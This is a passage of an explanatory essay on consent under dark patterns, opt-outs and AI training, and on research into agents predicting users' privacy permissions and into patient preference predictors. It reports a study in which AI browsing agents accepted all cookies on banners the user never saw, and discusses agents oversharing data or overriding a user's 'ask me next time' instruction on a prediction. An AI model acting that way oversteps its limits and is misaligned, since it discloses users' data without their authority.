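California has a more general rule, that "agreement obtained through use of dark patterns does not constitute consent." Its privacy statute defines a dark pattern by its substantial effect on a user's autonomy or choice, so a regulator does not have to prove fraud. Strahilevitz thinks this matters because some of the most effective designs contain no false statement. He proposes a symmetry test, under which a site that asks "Are you sure?" when people decline should ask the same when they accept. California's later regulations also require symmetry, and a banner that offers only "Accept All" and "Preferences" does not meet that requirement.

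The largest American case concerns Amazon's Prime subscription. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and obstructing their attempts to cancel. Amazon settled in September 2025 for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give customers a clear button for declining Prime.

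Millions of people presumably wanted Prime, and the settlement does not show that any particular subscriber was unwilling. But an agent that reads "subscribed" in a customer's record can't tell whether the customer wanted Prime or meant to press something else. It would need to know what the screen looked like when the customer pressed the button. Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that contracts made through dark patterns could also be voidable, so the ordinary rule about unread terms may not apply to them.

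### When silence is the only answer

Many people respond to a cookie banner by closing it. In the study by Farronato and colleagues, 52.2 per cent of participants believed that closing the banner rejected cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. Because so many people misunderstand what closing the banner does, treating it as consent clearly fails Bolinger's requirement of public knowledge.

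Leaving default settings unchanged is also weak evidence of consent. The British advertising industry's trade body once argued that a browser's default settings could amount to consent to tracking. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) replies that, by the same logic, people whose browsers fail to block spyware would have consented to it.

Companies that train AI models on public posts often rely on an opt-out. In spring 2025 Meta told its European users that it would train models on adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and linked to a form for objecting. A German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training. On 23 May 2025 the court refused, and Meta started training a few days later.

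In urgent proceedings, the court accepted that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in developing AI instead of on consent. The opt-out mattered because it reduced the burden on users, as did the option to make their posts private. Some people took the ruling to mean that users who had not objected had agreed, but the court did not say that, and under the GDPR silence and inactivity cannot be consent.

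Simmons's board meeting helps show whether silence after such a notice could still be consent in the moral sense. Meta's users had several weeks to object and a form for doing so, and objecting did them no serious harm. The problem is his first condition, that the person knows the situation calls for her consent. The board members were in the room when the chairman asked, but many of Meta's users probably deleted the emailed notice unread. People who appeared in someone else's posts but had no account received no notice.

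Using the invented figures, suppose that 700 people in 1,000 are unwilling and only one in five of them notices the message and objects. The other 560 stay silent along with the 300 willing people, so the chance that a silent person is willing is 35 per cent. Silence is then about as informative as a click on the manipulative banner. A company could do better by checking who opened the message and spent time on it, since silence from those people is stronger evidence of willingness.

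Opt-out rules can still be sensible. Farronato and colleagues calculate that, if each website must ask about cookies, users are best off when the banner shows every option clearly and closing it counts as acceptance. Most of their participants wanted to accept, so the rule saves them time. This argument for presumed consent is strongest where most people are willing and a mistake is easy to reverse. Cookies come reasonably close to meeting both conditions, but it is much harder to remove someone's posts from a model that has already learned from them.

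The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a reform package proposed in November 2025, takes a similar approach. It would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, and give people an unconditional right to object. For cookies, it would require a one-click refusal, stop websites from asking again for six months, and make most of them follow a preference set once in the browser. Farronato and colleagues found that a single browser setting would benefit users far more than any improvement to banners. If the reform gives companies a firmer legal basis for training on people's posts, they will have less reason to say that those people agreed.

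### The advertising agency and Ana's voice

The agency that wants to clone Ana's voice might look first at the terms she accepted. Social platforms commonly ask users for a broad licence to host, copy and adapt what they post. Ana probably expected to grant some licence like this, because the platform couldn't show her posts to anyone without it. But people don't expect these terms to let someone use a synthetic version of their voice to sell a product.

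Ana accepted those terms to post on one platform, but the recordings of her talks may be elsewhere, perhaps on a conference's website. Her agreement was with the platform, so the agency would have to show that the licence extends to outside companies and covers her voice as well as her words.

Suppose the terms did allow partners, in section 14, to create synthetic voices from users' recordings. A court might hold that the clause is part of the contract, though it could also strike it out as unfair. Either way, the NameDrop experiments suggest that Ana would not have seen it. An agent working for the agency should ask the agency's lawyers about the clause and should not treat it as evidence of what Ana decided.

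A setting labelled "Allow partners to create new content from my recordings", switched on by default, would be no better as evidence of consent. If it were off by default and Ana had turned it on, her deliberate choice would be much stronger evidence. The agency would still have to ask whether "new content" includes adverts, and for whom. It can find out by writing to her with the script, the product, the fee and the length of the campaign, and making it as easy to refuse as to accept.

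### When an agent clicks "accept"

Agents now handle cookie banners and terms on their users' behalf. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested three then-current models on several cookie banners, with ten attempts per model at each banner. When the banner could be ignored, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all cookies every time, while GPT-4o left it alone. When a banner blocked the page, GPT-4o accepted eight times out of ten and the others always did. All three avoided accepting a crude banner full of false urgency, but none ever opened the detailed settings. Newer models may be better at spotting manipulation, but even when a banner isn't manipulative, the agent is answering a question that the user has not seen.

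*Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) found that in the ten seconds after an agent's consent click, the browser contacted about nine new domains on average, compared with 0.4 after an ordinary click.

An agent that accepts every banner does so whether or not the user is willing. Its click is therefore no evidence of willingness, and by Bayes' rule the chance that the user is willing stays at 30 per cent. The website's log is the same as if the user had read the banner and agreed.

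Whether an agent's click on "I agree" makes a contract is a separate question from whether the user consented. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI systems are not agents in the traditional legal sense. But Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that software can probably bind its user under an electronic transactions statute that most American states have adopted, even if no human reviews the deal. *Delegating to Machines* adds that the user may be able to escape a mistaken contract if the system gave no chance to correct the error. Rida's *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (2025) says that in Europe an agent's acceptance generally binds the user only within the authority that the user gave it, unless the other side could reasonably believe that the agent had more.

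Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* asks whether acceptance happens when the user configures the agent or when the agent later clicks. The configuration is the better place to look for consent, since it is the only step the user took. An instruction to refuse all optional tracking is express consent to the refusals, and the agent merely delivers it. An instruction to buy a train ticket covers the terms required to buy one, if those terms are usual, but not an optional marketing box.

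Agents could handle consent terms better than people manage alone. Nouwens and colleagues found that, among consent banners that listed their tracking companies, the typical one listed 315, with descriptions that would take about half an hour to read. They suggest that a browser agent or a knowledgeable friend could handle such details for the user. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) warns that agents may get people's preferences wrong and leave them with less power over their own choices. The risk is smaller when the agent follows an instruction than when it guesses what the person wants.

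Suppose Ana's agent books the second restaurant through a website with a pre-ticked box that lets "selected partners" send her offers. The agent leaves the box ticked and confirms the booking. The website stores Ana's name, the time and the words "consent given", and a year later a marketing company's agent finds what looks like her express consent. An accurate record would show that Ana's agent accepted the terms to get a table and that Ana never saw the box. The restaurant might still be able to charge her its usual no-show fee, but the marketing company would have no grounds for thinking she wanted its offers.

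## How well do past decisions predict a person's answer?

A user's own answers to an agent are evidence of what the user wants, while an agent's habit of accepting every cookie banner is not. After a few months with an assistant, someone may have told it dozens of times what it can share and with whom. Researchers have begun to test whether a model can predict the next answer from such a record, so that agents can interrupt people less. A correct prediction could help an agent decide which questions are worth asking, but it is not consent.

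### Two hundred people train an assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. Participants read short invented scenarios from eight domains, including health, finance, travel and entertainment. In one example, a user asks for last year's tax filing details and a tax tool requests the user's Social Security number. Participants could tell the assistant to always share the data, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it.

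Participants' answers had patterns that a model could learn. They chose "always share" for 56 per cent of entertainment data but only 22 per cent of financial data. About 85 per cent of participants either allowed everything or refused everything within entertainment, and the same was true for smart-home devices. Fewer than half were that consistent in shopping, finance and travel.

The team's hybrid model combines in-context learning with collaborative filtering. In-context learning means putting examples in a language model's prompt so that it continues the pattern, without retraining it. Here the prompt held a person's past answers and a few facts such as age range, education and attitude to privacy. Collaborative filtering, the method behind many film recommendations, finds people who have answered alike and uses their choices to predict each other's missing answers. The hybrid model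 adds the most confident of these predictions to the prompt as further examples.

| What the hybrid model had to go on | Share of requests it decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Past decisions from 1 to 4 scenarios | 100% | 77.7% |
| Past decisions from 4 to 16 scenarios | 100% | 85.1% |
| The same, but only high-confidence predictions | 25.9% | 94.4% |

The 94 per cent accuracy in the last row is easy to misread because it covers only the requests that the high-confidence version decides. Out of 1,000 requests, it would decide 259, get about 15 of them wrong and hand the other 741 back to the user. That might still save the user a worthwhile number of decisions.

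For people with no history, the model's accuracy was 66.9 per cent, lower than that of a program that shared everything, because "always share" made up 69.3 per cent of the decisions in the test. However, that program would have disclosed every item that people wanted to withhold, whereas the model identified about 69 per cent of the refusals. Accuracy counts a needless refusal and an unwanted disclosure as equally bad, which few users would. Even with the full history, the model would have shared 15 per cent of the data that participants had said never to share.

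### The people who wanted to be asked

The test also left out everyone's "ask me next time" answers, because Wu and colleagues counted only "always" and "never" as settled preferences. That is a reasonable way to get a clean dataset, but it excludes many answers. When the data was necessary for the task, participants on average chose "always" 34 per cent of the time and "never" 11 per cent, so more than half the time they asked the assistant to check with them again.

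Someone who answers "yes, but ask me next time" has told the agent to ask again before sharing her data. If the agent instead shares it because a model predicts she will say yes, it disobeys her, even if the prediction is correct.

Cui, Ding and Bi (2026), in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents*, reanalysed the same data, counting only "always share" as permission to act automatically and the other three answers as permission not granted. They also tested their model on people whose past decisions it had never seen. Given one item that a participant would always share and one that the participant would not, the model ranked the first higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This result isn't directly comparable with 85.1 per cent, since both the task and the available history differ, but it is closer to the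 decision an agent faces with a new user about whether it may act without asking.

### How a model learns to overshare

In five of each participant's twenty permission questions, the researchers had the assistant request some data that the task did not need. Every permission question carried a warning that this could happen. Participants shared the unnecessary data 78.2 per cent of the time when they believed the assistant's claim that it was necessary, and about 38 per cent of the time when they recognised that it was not. Much of the oversharing therefore came from misunderstanding what the task required rather than from a relaxed attitude to privacy.

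A model trained on these choices can't distinguish people who were happy to share from people who wrongly thought they had to. Both choices are recorded as "share", and training rewards the model for matching what people chose. Among the settled answers about unnecessary data that participants thought was necessary, "always" outnumbered "never" by about three to one. A model that learned to share such data would therefore score well, and its developers would mistake the oversharing for accuracy.

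Automation can make the mistake worse. Suppose a restaurant booking site tells a user that it needs her date of birth, and she believes it and agrees. An agent that learns from this will give her date of birth to the next booking site without showing her the request, so she can't notice that a restaurant has no use for it. If the agent also adds its own approvals to her history, one mistake can soon look like a firm preference.

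In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with smartphone permissions. They collected 14,682 decisions about whether apps could use things like the camera, contacts or location, and 307 short statements of participants' privacy preferences. Language models matched the majority's choice in up to 86 per cent of tasks. Models generally came closer to a person's own decisions when given that person's statement, but following those preferences strictly could be less safe, because people tended to allow too much.

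An agent can avoid some of this by checking whether the task needs the data before it predicts whether the user would share it. If a restaurant can take a booking without a date of birth, the agent should leave the field blank, even if the user has shared it freely before. But the agent shouldn't share data it expects the user to withhold just because the task needs it. Participants withheld Social Security numbers in about 46 per cent of cases where the task needed them. Wu and colleagues classify this as "under-permissioning", but it may just as well be a considered choice to go without the service.

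### How ARIEL reasons from past decisions

Most prediction systems look for a general pattern in what someone has allowed. Flemings, Yi and colleagues, in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, propose a stricter test, which is whether a particular earlier decision logically settles the new one. Their system, ARIEL, works in five steps:

1. It describes each request by the five parameters of contextual integrity: data type, subject, sender, recipient and transmission principle. Past requests sit in its memory in the same form, each with the user's verdict.
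2. A language model builds a ladder of levels for every parameter except the subject, who is always the user. Higher levels mean more sensitive data, a less trusted recipient, a sender with less authority, or a purpose with weaker safeguards. The model infers the order from the user's own decisions where it can, and from general social norms where it can't.
3. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks only at past requests that differ from it in one parameter at most.
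4. It places the two differing values on the ladder and applies two rules. An approval carries over to anything at the same level or lower, and a refusal carries over to anything at the same level or higher.
5. Each past decision that settles the matter counts as one vote, and the majority wins. If there is a tie, or no past decision applies, ARIEL passes the request to the user.

If the new value has level *p* and the old one has level *p′*, an approval carries over when *p* ≤ *p′*, and a refusal carries over when *p′* ≤ *p*.

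Flemings and colleagues illustrate the rules with Social Security numbers, which Americans often have to give in full or in part. Suppose a bank asks for one to open an account, and only the data type changes.

| What the user decided before | New request | What ARIEL does |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the full number | Part of the number | Shares it |
| Refused part of the number | The full number | Refuses |
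| Approved part of the number | The full number | Asks the user |
| Refused the full number | Part of the number | Asks the user |

A less strict system might guess the person's answer in the last two rows. Someone who gave a bank the last four digits of her number is evidently willing to deal with the bank, but she has not said whether she would share the other five. A person who refused to give the whole number may have been willing to give part of it.

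How well the rules work depends on the ladders. A ladder that a model produced for one participant covered every kind of data with six levels, from public information at the bottom to medical records at the top. If a ladder that coarse puts the full and partial numbers on the same level, approving either one counts as approving the other, and the third row of the table changes from "asks" to "shares".

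### Ana's second restaurant

Ana once let her agent give her phone number to a restaurant to confirm a table, and now a second restaurant wants it. The data type, the data subject (Ana), the sender (her agent) and the purpose are the same. Only the recipient has changed, so ARIEL can compare the two requests. If the model rates the second restaurant as trustworthy as the first, Ana's approval carries over and the agent shares the number. If the model rates it as less trustworthy, perhaps because the restaurant has no website and dozens of complaints, the agent asks her.

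If the second restaurant also wants to send her offers, both the recipient and the purpose have changed. ARIEL then finds no comparable decision, so it asks her. This would have flagged the pre-ticked marketing box if the agent had described it as part of the request.

The result seems right, though it is based on less information about Ana than the word "personalised" implies. She has made one decision about one restaurant, so the model must estimate how far she trusts restaurants mostly from general norms. ARIEL also considers each request separately. An agent that gave her number to fifty restaurants while looking for a table could pass the same comparison fifty times, even though the number of disclosures might bother her more than any single one.

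### What ARIEL gained by asking

Flemings and colleagues tested ARIEL on answers from two older surveys. One asked people what a voice assistant could share about them, and the other concerned information about students. They used 500 participants from the first survey and 302 from the second. Each person supplied 60 decisions as history and 10 for the system to predict. The researchers removed neutral and unclear answers, which again makes the task tidier than real life.

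ARIEL was compared with four simpler ways of using the same language models. The table gives the results for GPT-5. The F1 score is for approvals, and it combines the share of the system's approvals that were right with the share of the user's approvals that it found. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Voice assistant: F1 | Requests decided, of 5,000 | Student data: F1 | Requests decided, of 3,020 |
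|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own sense of privacy norms | 27.1 | 5,000 | 62.9 | 3,020 |
| A list of norms from the survey | 58.4 | 5,000 | 51.2 | 3,020 |
| The person's past decisions | 79.0 | 5,000 | 74.0 | 3,020 |
| Past decisions, with the option to abstain | 80.0 | 4,921 | 74.4 | 2,961 |
| ARIEL | 87.4 | 3,810 | 84.8 | 1,603 |

Past decisions helped far more than general norms did. A norm describes what most people accept, and these participants often disagreed with most people.

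ARIEL has the highest scores, but it answered only 76 per cent of the voice-assistant requests and 53 per cent of those about students. To see how much of its advantage came from skipping the hard ones, the researchers checked how the plain method with past decisions scored on only the requests that ARIEL decided. The plain method scored 85.7 on the voice-assistant data and 82.0 on the student data, close behind ARIEL. On the requests that ARIEL passed to the user, it scored only 60.4 and 65.3. So roughly three-quarters or more of ARIEL's lead over that method came from leaving harder requests to the user, and the logic added two or three points.

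When GPT-5 had the option to abstain, it did so for fewer than 2 per cent of requests, so language models did not seem to take into account how little evidence they had. ARIEL's rules let a user see how little evidence there is and trace an answer to the past decision behind it. Tracing an answer is hard when a model reports only that something fits the user's preferences.

The researchers examined 20 of ARIEL's errors on the voice-assistant data, using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten came from a badly ordered ladder, often because a recipient such as "housemates" appeared only once or twice in the person's history. In five more, the model put a value on the wrong level. The remaining five came from people who contradicted themselves. One had refused to let a banking service have account details for making transactions, but allowed the same disclosure when no purpose was stated. ARIEL's inference from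 the refusal was sound but gave the wrong answer. The participant may have clicked carelessly or imagined a harmless purpose.

### What an average hides

Overall accuracy depends heavily on easy cases. Wu and colleagues' model was right every time about sharing fitness goals and hobbies, on which participants largely agreed. It was right only 59 per cent of the time about payment details and 62 per cent about personal identification numbers. Most of the payment errors were refusals to share data that people would have shared, which is safer than sharing data they would have withheld. But for employment details and travel history, the model would have disclosed 29 per cent of what people wanted to withhold.

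Serious requests are also rare, so they hardly affect average accuracy. For example, if a person receives 980 trivial requests and 20 serious ones, a model that correctly predicts their answer to 95 per cent of the trivial requests and 60 per cent of the serious ones scores 94.3 per cent overall, but gets eight of the 20 serious ones wrong. The accuracy an agent needs before it acts should therefore depend on how much harm a mistake would do, rather than being the same for all requests.

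Averages also hide differences between people. Wu and colleagues' model was right 98 per cent of the time for the fifth of users it predicted best, and 70 per cent for the fifth it predicted worst. For one participant it reached only 49 per cent. This person shared freely in travel, health and smart-home scenarios but refused in finance, shopping and social ones. Those preferences are sensible, but each group of answers misled the model about the other. Groschupp and colleagues found agreement as low as 27 per cent for some individuals, so an agent that did the opposite of what the model advised would have matched those users' choices more often.

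Predictions are worse still when a model is given a person's attitudes but none of her decisions. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models information about 1,000 real people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models predicted each person's answers to questions about sharing data, usually on a four- or five-point scale. The best model was right 40.4 per cent of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning barely helped, which suggests that the models needed more information about each person. People who used AI a lot were the hardest to predict. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treated familiarity with AI as a sign of willingness to share data with it.

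### When people change their minds

A person may no longer stand by a past decision. When a model disagreed with a participant in the smartphone study, Groschupp and colleagues showed the participant the model's choice and its reasons. These disagreements had counted as the model's errors, but participants then preferred the model's choice in 49 per cent of them. Some participants had probably missed something when they first decided, and others may have deferred to a confident explanation.

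When a person's hasty first answer differs from her considered one, it is harder to say which a model should predict. By the usual measure, a model scores higher for reproducing the first answer. But an agent that substitutes its own view of what the user would think on reflection can justify almost anything. It would be safer to show her the disagreement and let her choose, as the researchers did.

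People's preferences also change with their circumstances. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026), Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues had a language model condense people's past answers into short written profiles. A model given these profiles predicted decisions in the voice-assistant survey with up to 87 per cent accuracy. Profiles made from one survey could also reproduce the overall spread of answers in another taken a few years earlier or later, but they matched less closely when the surveys were nearly a decade apart. A user can at least read and correct a written profile. *How Agents Ask for Permission*, a survey of 21 research papers and systems, found that few let people edit or revoke permissions they had already given, although most of the commercial agents it examined did.

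### Survey answers and real conduct

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people answering questions about imaginary situations. Their answers had no real consequences, such as losing a booking by refusing or having a stranger come to the door after agreeing. Wu and colleagues also began by asking participants about their privacy concerns, hoping to get answers closer to their real preferences. This may have made participants more careful than they would be when busy.

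The "privacy paradox" is the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Flemings and Annavaram found signs of it in their data. Models given only a person's stated attitudes to privacy often predicted her answers less well than models given only her experience with AI. The answers were mostly people's own reports of what they do or would do, so the models could be worse at predicting what people actually do.

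A model trained on what people actually do online would predict their conduct better, but it would also learn from choices that a design had steered them into, such as boxes they left ticked and banners they accepted to get rid of them. Survey answers have the opposite fault, since they show what people prefer when refusing has no drawbacks.

### From private permissions to public posts

Participants in these studies were also saying yes or no to requests. They knew what data someone wanted and, in most cases, who wanted it and why. Ana wasn't answering a request from an insurer when she posted publicly, so her posts give a model no past decision to learn from.

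Even a genuine past answer may not hold in a new setting. In the experiment reported in *It's My Agent, Not Me* (2025), participants' judgements of whether disclosures were acceptable changed when an AI agent was involved. People sharing their own information became less willing to accept most versions of a disclosure that fully identified them. Flemings and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for ARIEL, because neither of its test surveys was about agents acting for people. If involving an agent changes people's answers, sharing the information with an insurance company instead of a friendly audience probably changes them more.

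ARIEL is poorly suited to cases like the advertising agency's request. Ana's nearest past decision was to let people hear recordings of her talks. The agency wants a synthetic voice instead of a recording, for its own use instead of an audience's, to sell a product. At least three of the five parameters have changed, so ARIEL would find no comparable decision and pass the request to the user, which here is the agency. ARIEL is designed for users whose own data is at stake. When the data is someone else's, the safeguard fails because the agent asks a user who has no right to answer.

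## May a prediction stand in for consent when nobody can ask?

Some patients cannot answer questions about their own treatment, so someone else has to decide for them. Doctors and philosophers have argued for decades about how that person should decide, and since 2007 researchers have proposed software to predict what the patient would choose. That debate is the closest precedent for an AI agent acting on a prediction of someone's answer.

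### Deciding as the patient would

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) begin *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stopped. Lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain, and six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. The emergency exception lets doctors start treatment without consent, but it doesn't settle whether they should continue. S left no advance directive, a document setting out how a person wants to be treated if they can no longer decide. Her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted.

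A surrogate, usually a close relative, decides for a patient who cannot decide for herself. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the usual order of standards for these decisions. If the patient said what treatment she wanted, in a directive or in conversation, the surrogate should follow that. If she didn't, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means making the choice she would have made, judging by her values and past decisions. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate should choose whatever is best for her.

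*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would decide in these circumstances if she could, and a moral claim that people should act on the answer. The answer is a case of hypothetical consent.

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. Researchers test them by asking people which treatments they would want in an imagined illness, then asking their surrogates to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that across 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the guesses were right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand did not help. But among the studies collected in *Advance Care Planning in the Context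 of Dementia*, agreement ranged from 33 to 100 per cent, and a small study from 1994 found that earlier discussion did improve accuracy.

People choosing for a patient may project their own wishes onto the patient. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 6,000 people considered what surrogates should choose for imaginary 85-year-olds. Respondents who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves were more likely to recommend it. They were less likely to recommend it for patients with dementia, even when the patient had requested it in an advance directive. The respondents were not deciding for anyone they loved, so real surrogates may behave differently.

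### Predicting from similar people

Shalowitz's team tested whether a simple rule could predict a patient's wishes as well as a relative could. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. Otherwise it predicted a refusal. On the scenarios with enough data for a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. The rule used no information about individual patients, so knowing the patient personally gave surrogates no measurable advantage over knowing what most Americans want.

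Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. They suggested asking many people what treatment they would want in hypothetical illnesses, and recording characteristics such as age, religion and education. A statistical model could then estimate what a patient with similar characteristics would choose. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for this "patient preference predictor". It could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, or set a default that applies unless the surrogate objects. In its strongest role, people would have to follow the prediction unless they had a compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

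Critics object that such a predictor ignores the patient's own reasons. Suppose 90 per cent of women like S would refuse artificial nutrition. S might belong to the other 10 per cent, and even if she doesn't, her age and education are not reasons she would have given for refusing. On this view, respecting S means deciding on grounds she would have accepted, so an accurate prediction is not enough.

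The objection is convincing when relatives have evidence about S that the statistics leave out. It is weaker when they are guessing too, because a wrong guess doesn't respect her reasons either. Some people may also want others to use the statistics. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 1,169 people about what should happen if a car accident left them unable to decide. About 79 per cent supported using a predictor and 15 per cent opposed it. Using one for the supporters would follow their own wishes about how others decide for them. But a hospital can't tell which patients support this unless it asks them beforehand.

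### A model of one person

Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, called the P4, in 2024 to meet the objection about reasons. Developers would fine-tune a language model for each patient, which means training an existing model further on text by or about that person. The material could include health records, questionnaires and recorded consultations, as well as emails, blog posts, social media activity and shopping history. Developers could give the medical material more weight by repeating it more often in training. Doctors and relatives could then use the model to predict what the patient would choose and how strong her preference was. For S, it might predict that she would want artificial nutrition to continue, even if most women of her age would not.

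The best test of preference prediction so far comes partly from two critics of this proposal. Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, complained that nobody had tested a predictor, and the next year they and their colleagues published a prototype in the journal NEJM AI. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older Europeans. The task was to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained three models:

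- **Simple:** demographic data only.
- **Clinical:** information that a hospital would probably have in its electronic records.
- **Personalised:** richer information about the person's preferences.

The team divided the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test (fivefold cross-validation). Average accuracy was as high as 70.6 per cent, and all three models predicted participants' answers better than the participants' partners did.

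The prototype shows that software can match or beat relatives' accuracy on at least one important question, though it would still be wrong about roughly three people in ten. The prototype is weaker evidence for the P4, because it was trained on survey data rather than anyone's emails or posts.

Tests of language models have had mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, now an old model, used some of a person's choices between treatments to predict others with about 70 per cent accuracy. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five sample choices to 64 per cent with ten, then levelled off.

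*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), a reply to critics, cites a study with a more optimistic figure. Researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used the interviews to simulate each person with a language model. The simulations matched people's survey answers about 85 per cent as often as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85 per cent is therefore not the share of answers the simulations got right. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the simulations would have been right 68 per cent of the time.

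*Patient preference predictors revisited* (Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues, 2025) reports that hospitals had not adopted any of these predictors by October 2025. It attributes this more to the predictors' design than to their accuracy. It argues that developers have tried to imitate advance directives, which give a few general preferences, when doctors and families need help with particular decisions in a particular setting.

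### Are posts evidence of what someone values?

Many people post the version of their life that they want others to see. Critics of the P4 therefore doubt that a model trained on social media would learn a patient's real values. People may also avoid posting what they think about death because they fear being judged.

Earp and colleagues reply that developers could use other sources, such as interviews and questionnaires. They also cite evidence that some people express themselves more freely online than in person. These people tend to post more often and reveal more about their feelings, so software might be able to identify them. Earp and colleagues also point out that people perform for an audience in advance care planning too, for example by stressing family or religion more than they would in private.

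The last point is true, but someone filling in a directive knows that her answer may decide her treatment, so she has a good reason to drop any pose, unlike someone writing a post. A post can also be sincere without being relevant. Suppose Ana writes cheerfully about her diabetes to encourage people who have just been diagnosed. She may mean every word, but a model could wrongly conclude that she would accept any treatment to stay alive.

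A person who writes a directive also makes a decision about her future treatment. Funer and Hempeler quote the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who call directives "performative, not merely evidentiary". A candid post can at most help others guess what she would have decided.

### Typical views in a familiar voice

A fine-tuned model may also express the opinions most common in its original training data instead of the patient's. Starke and Jox warn that it could do this in the patient's favourite phrases, so her family would hear what most people think in words that sound like hers. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. They want to build such a model and test it.

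Some experiments suggest that language models can be poor at predicting an individual's choices. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models predicted individuals' choices about who should receive a kidney. Showing the models 20 of a person's own choices produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network fitted to the same examples reached 82 per cent accuracy, so the examples contained useful information that the language models failed to use. A study of consumer choices in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that simulations of real people predicted fewer than 60 per cent of their individual choices. Newer models may do better, and the kidney experiment put the examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. But families would need evidence that a model had learned from the patient before they accepted its prediction in place of her consent.

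### Predictions that nobody can check

When software helps diagnose a disease, doctors can often find out later whether it was right. Starke and Jox point out that end-of-life decisions can't be checked this way. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment can't say whether she would have agreed.

Earp and colleagues answer that this is true of every method, including asking her husband. Even a patient who recovers may have changed her mind because of the illness. They propose comparing predictors with surrogates on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing capacity. That comparison is a fair way to choose between methods, but it can't show whether a method is right about S. People's own answers are also an imperfect standard. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients unpredictably changed their preferences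 about end-of-life care.

### Permission to use the data

A patient may never have agreed to let anyone train a model on her emails. Earp and colleagues would ideally get her permission while she can give it, and would leave out her social media if she objected. If that isn't possible, they suggest asking her surrogate or using only public material, such as blog posts. They also say a hospital could run the model on its own computers, so no personal data goes to an outside company.

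Using local computers reduces the risk of a leak, but the patient still hasn't given permission. Limiting the model to public posts doesn't solve this either, for the same reasons that Ana's posts did not give the insurer her consent. The hospital has a better argument than the insurer because it would use the posts to treat the patient as she would wish, which may make the use appropriate even without her consent. Emails are harder to justify because other people wrote some of the correspondence.

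### Is the predictor needed at all?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's data shows what she wanted, because people can look at that evidence directly. If the data doesn't show this, Marchegiani argues, the predictor is unhelpful because it fills the gap with patterns from the general population and presents the result as personal.

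Marchegiani illustrates this with Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. Life support might save her, but she would be completely paralysed. Suppose she had told a close friend in a message a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and "hooked to a machine". Her family would learn more from that message, with its date and recipient, than from a model's summary. If she had never mentioned the subject, the model would still produce an answer, and her family might not realise that it had nothing to do with her.

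The evidence could also conflict. Alice might have spent years repeating her church's view that withdrawing life support is a sin, then told a friend she had doubts but hid them from her family. A model would probably give more weight to the older view because it appears more often.

Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would show the patient's relevant statements word for word, for and against treatment, with their dates and sources. The family and doctors would then decide how much each one matters. The search would expose more of the patient's private life, since looking for her views on life support could also reveal an affair. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

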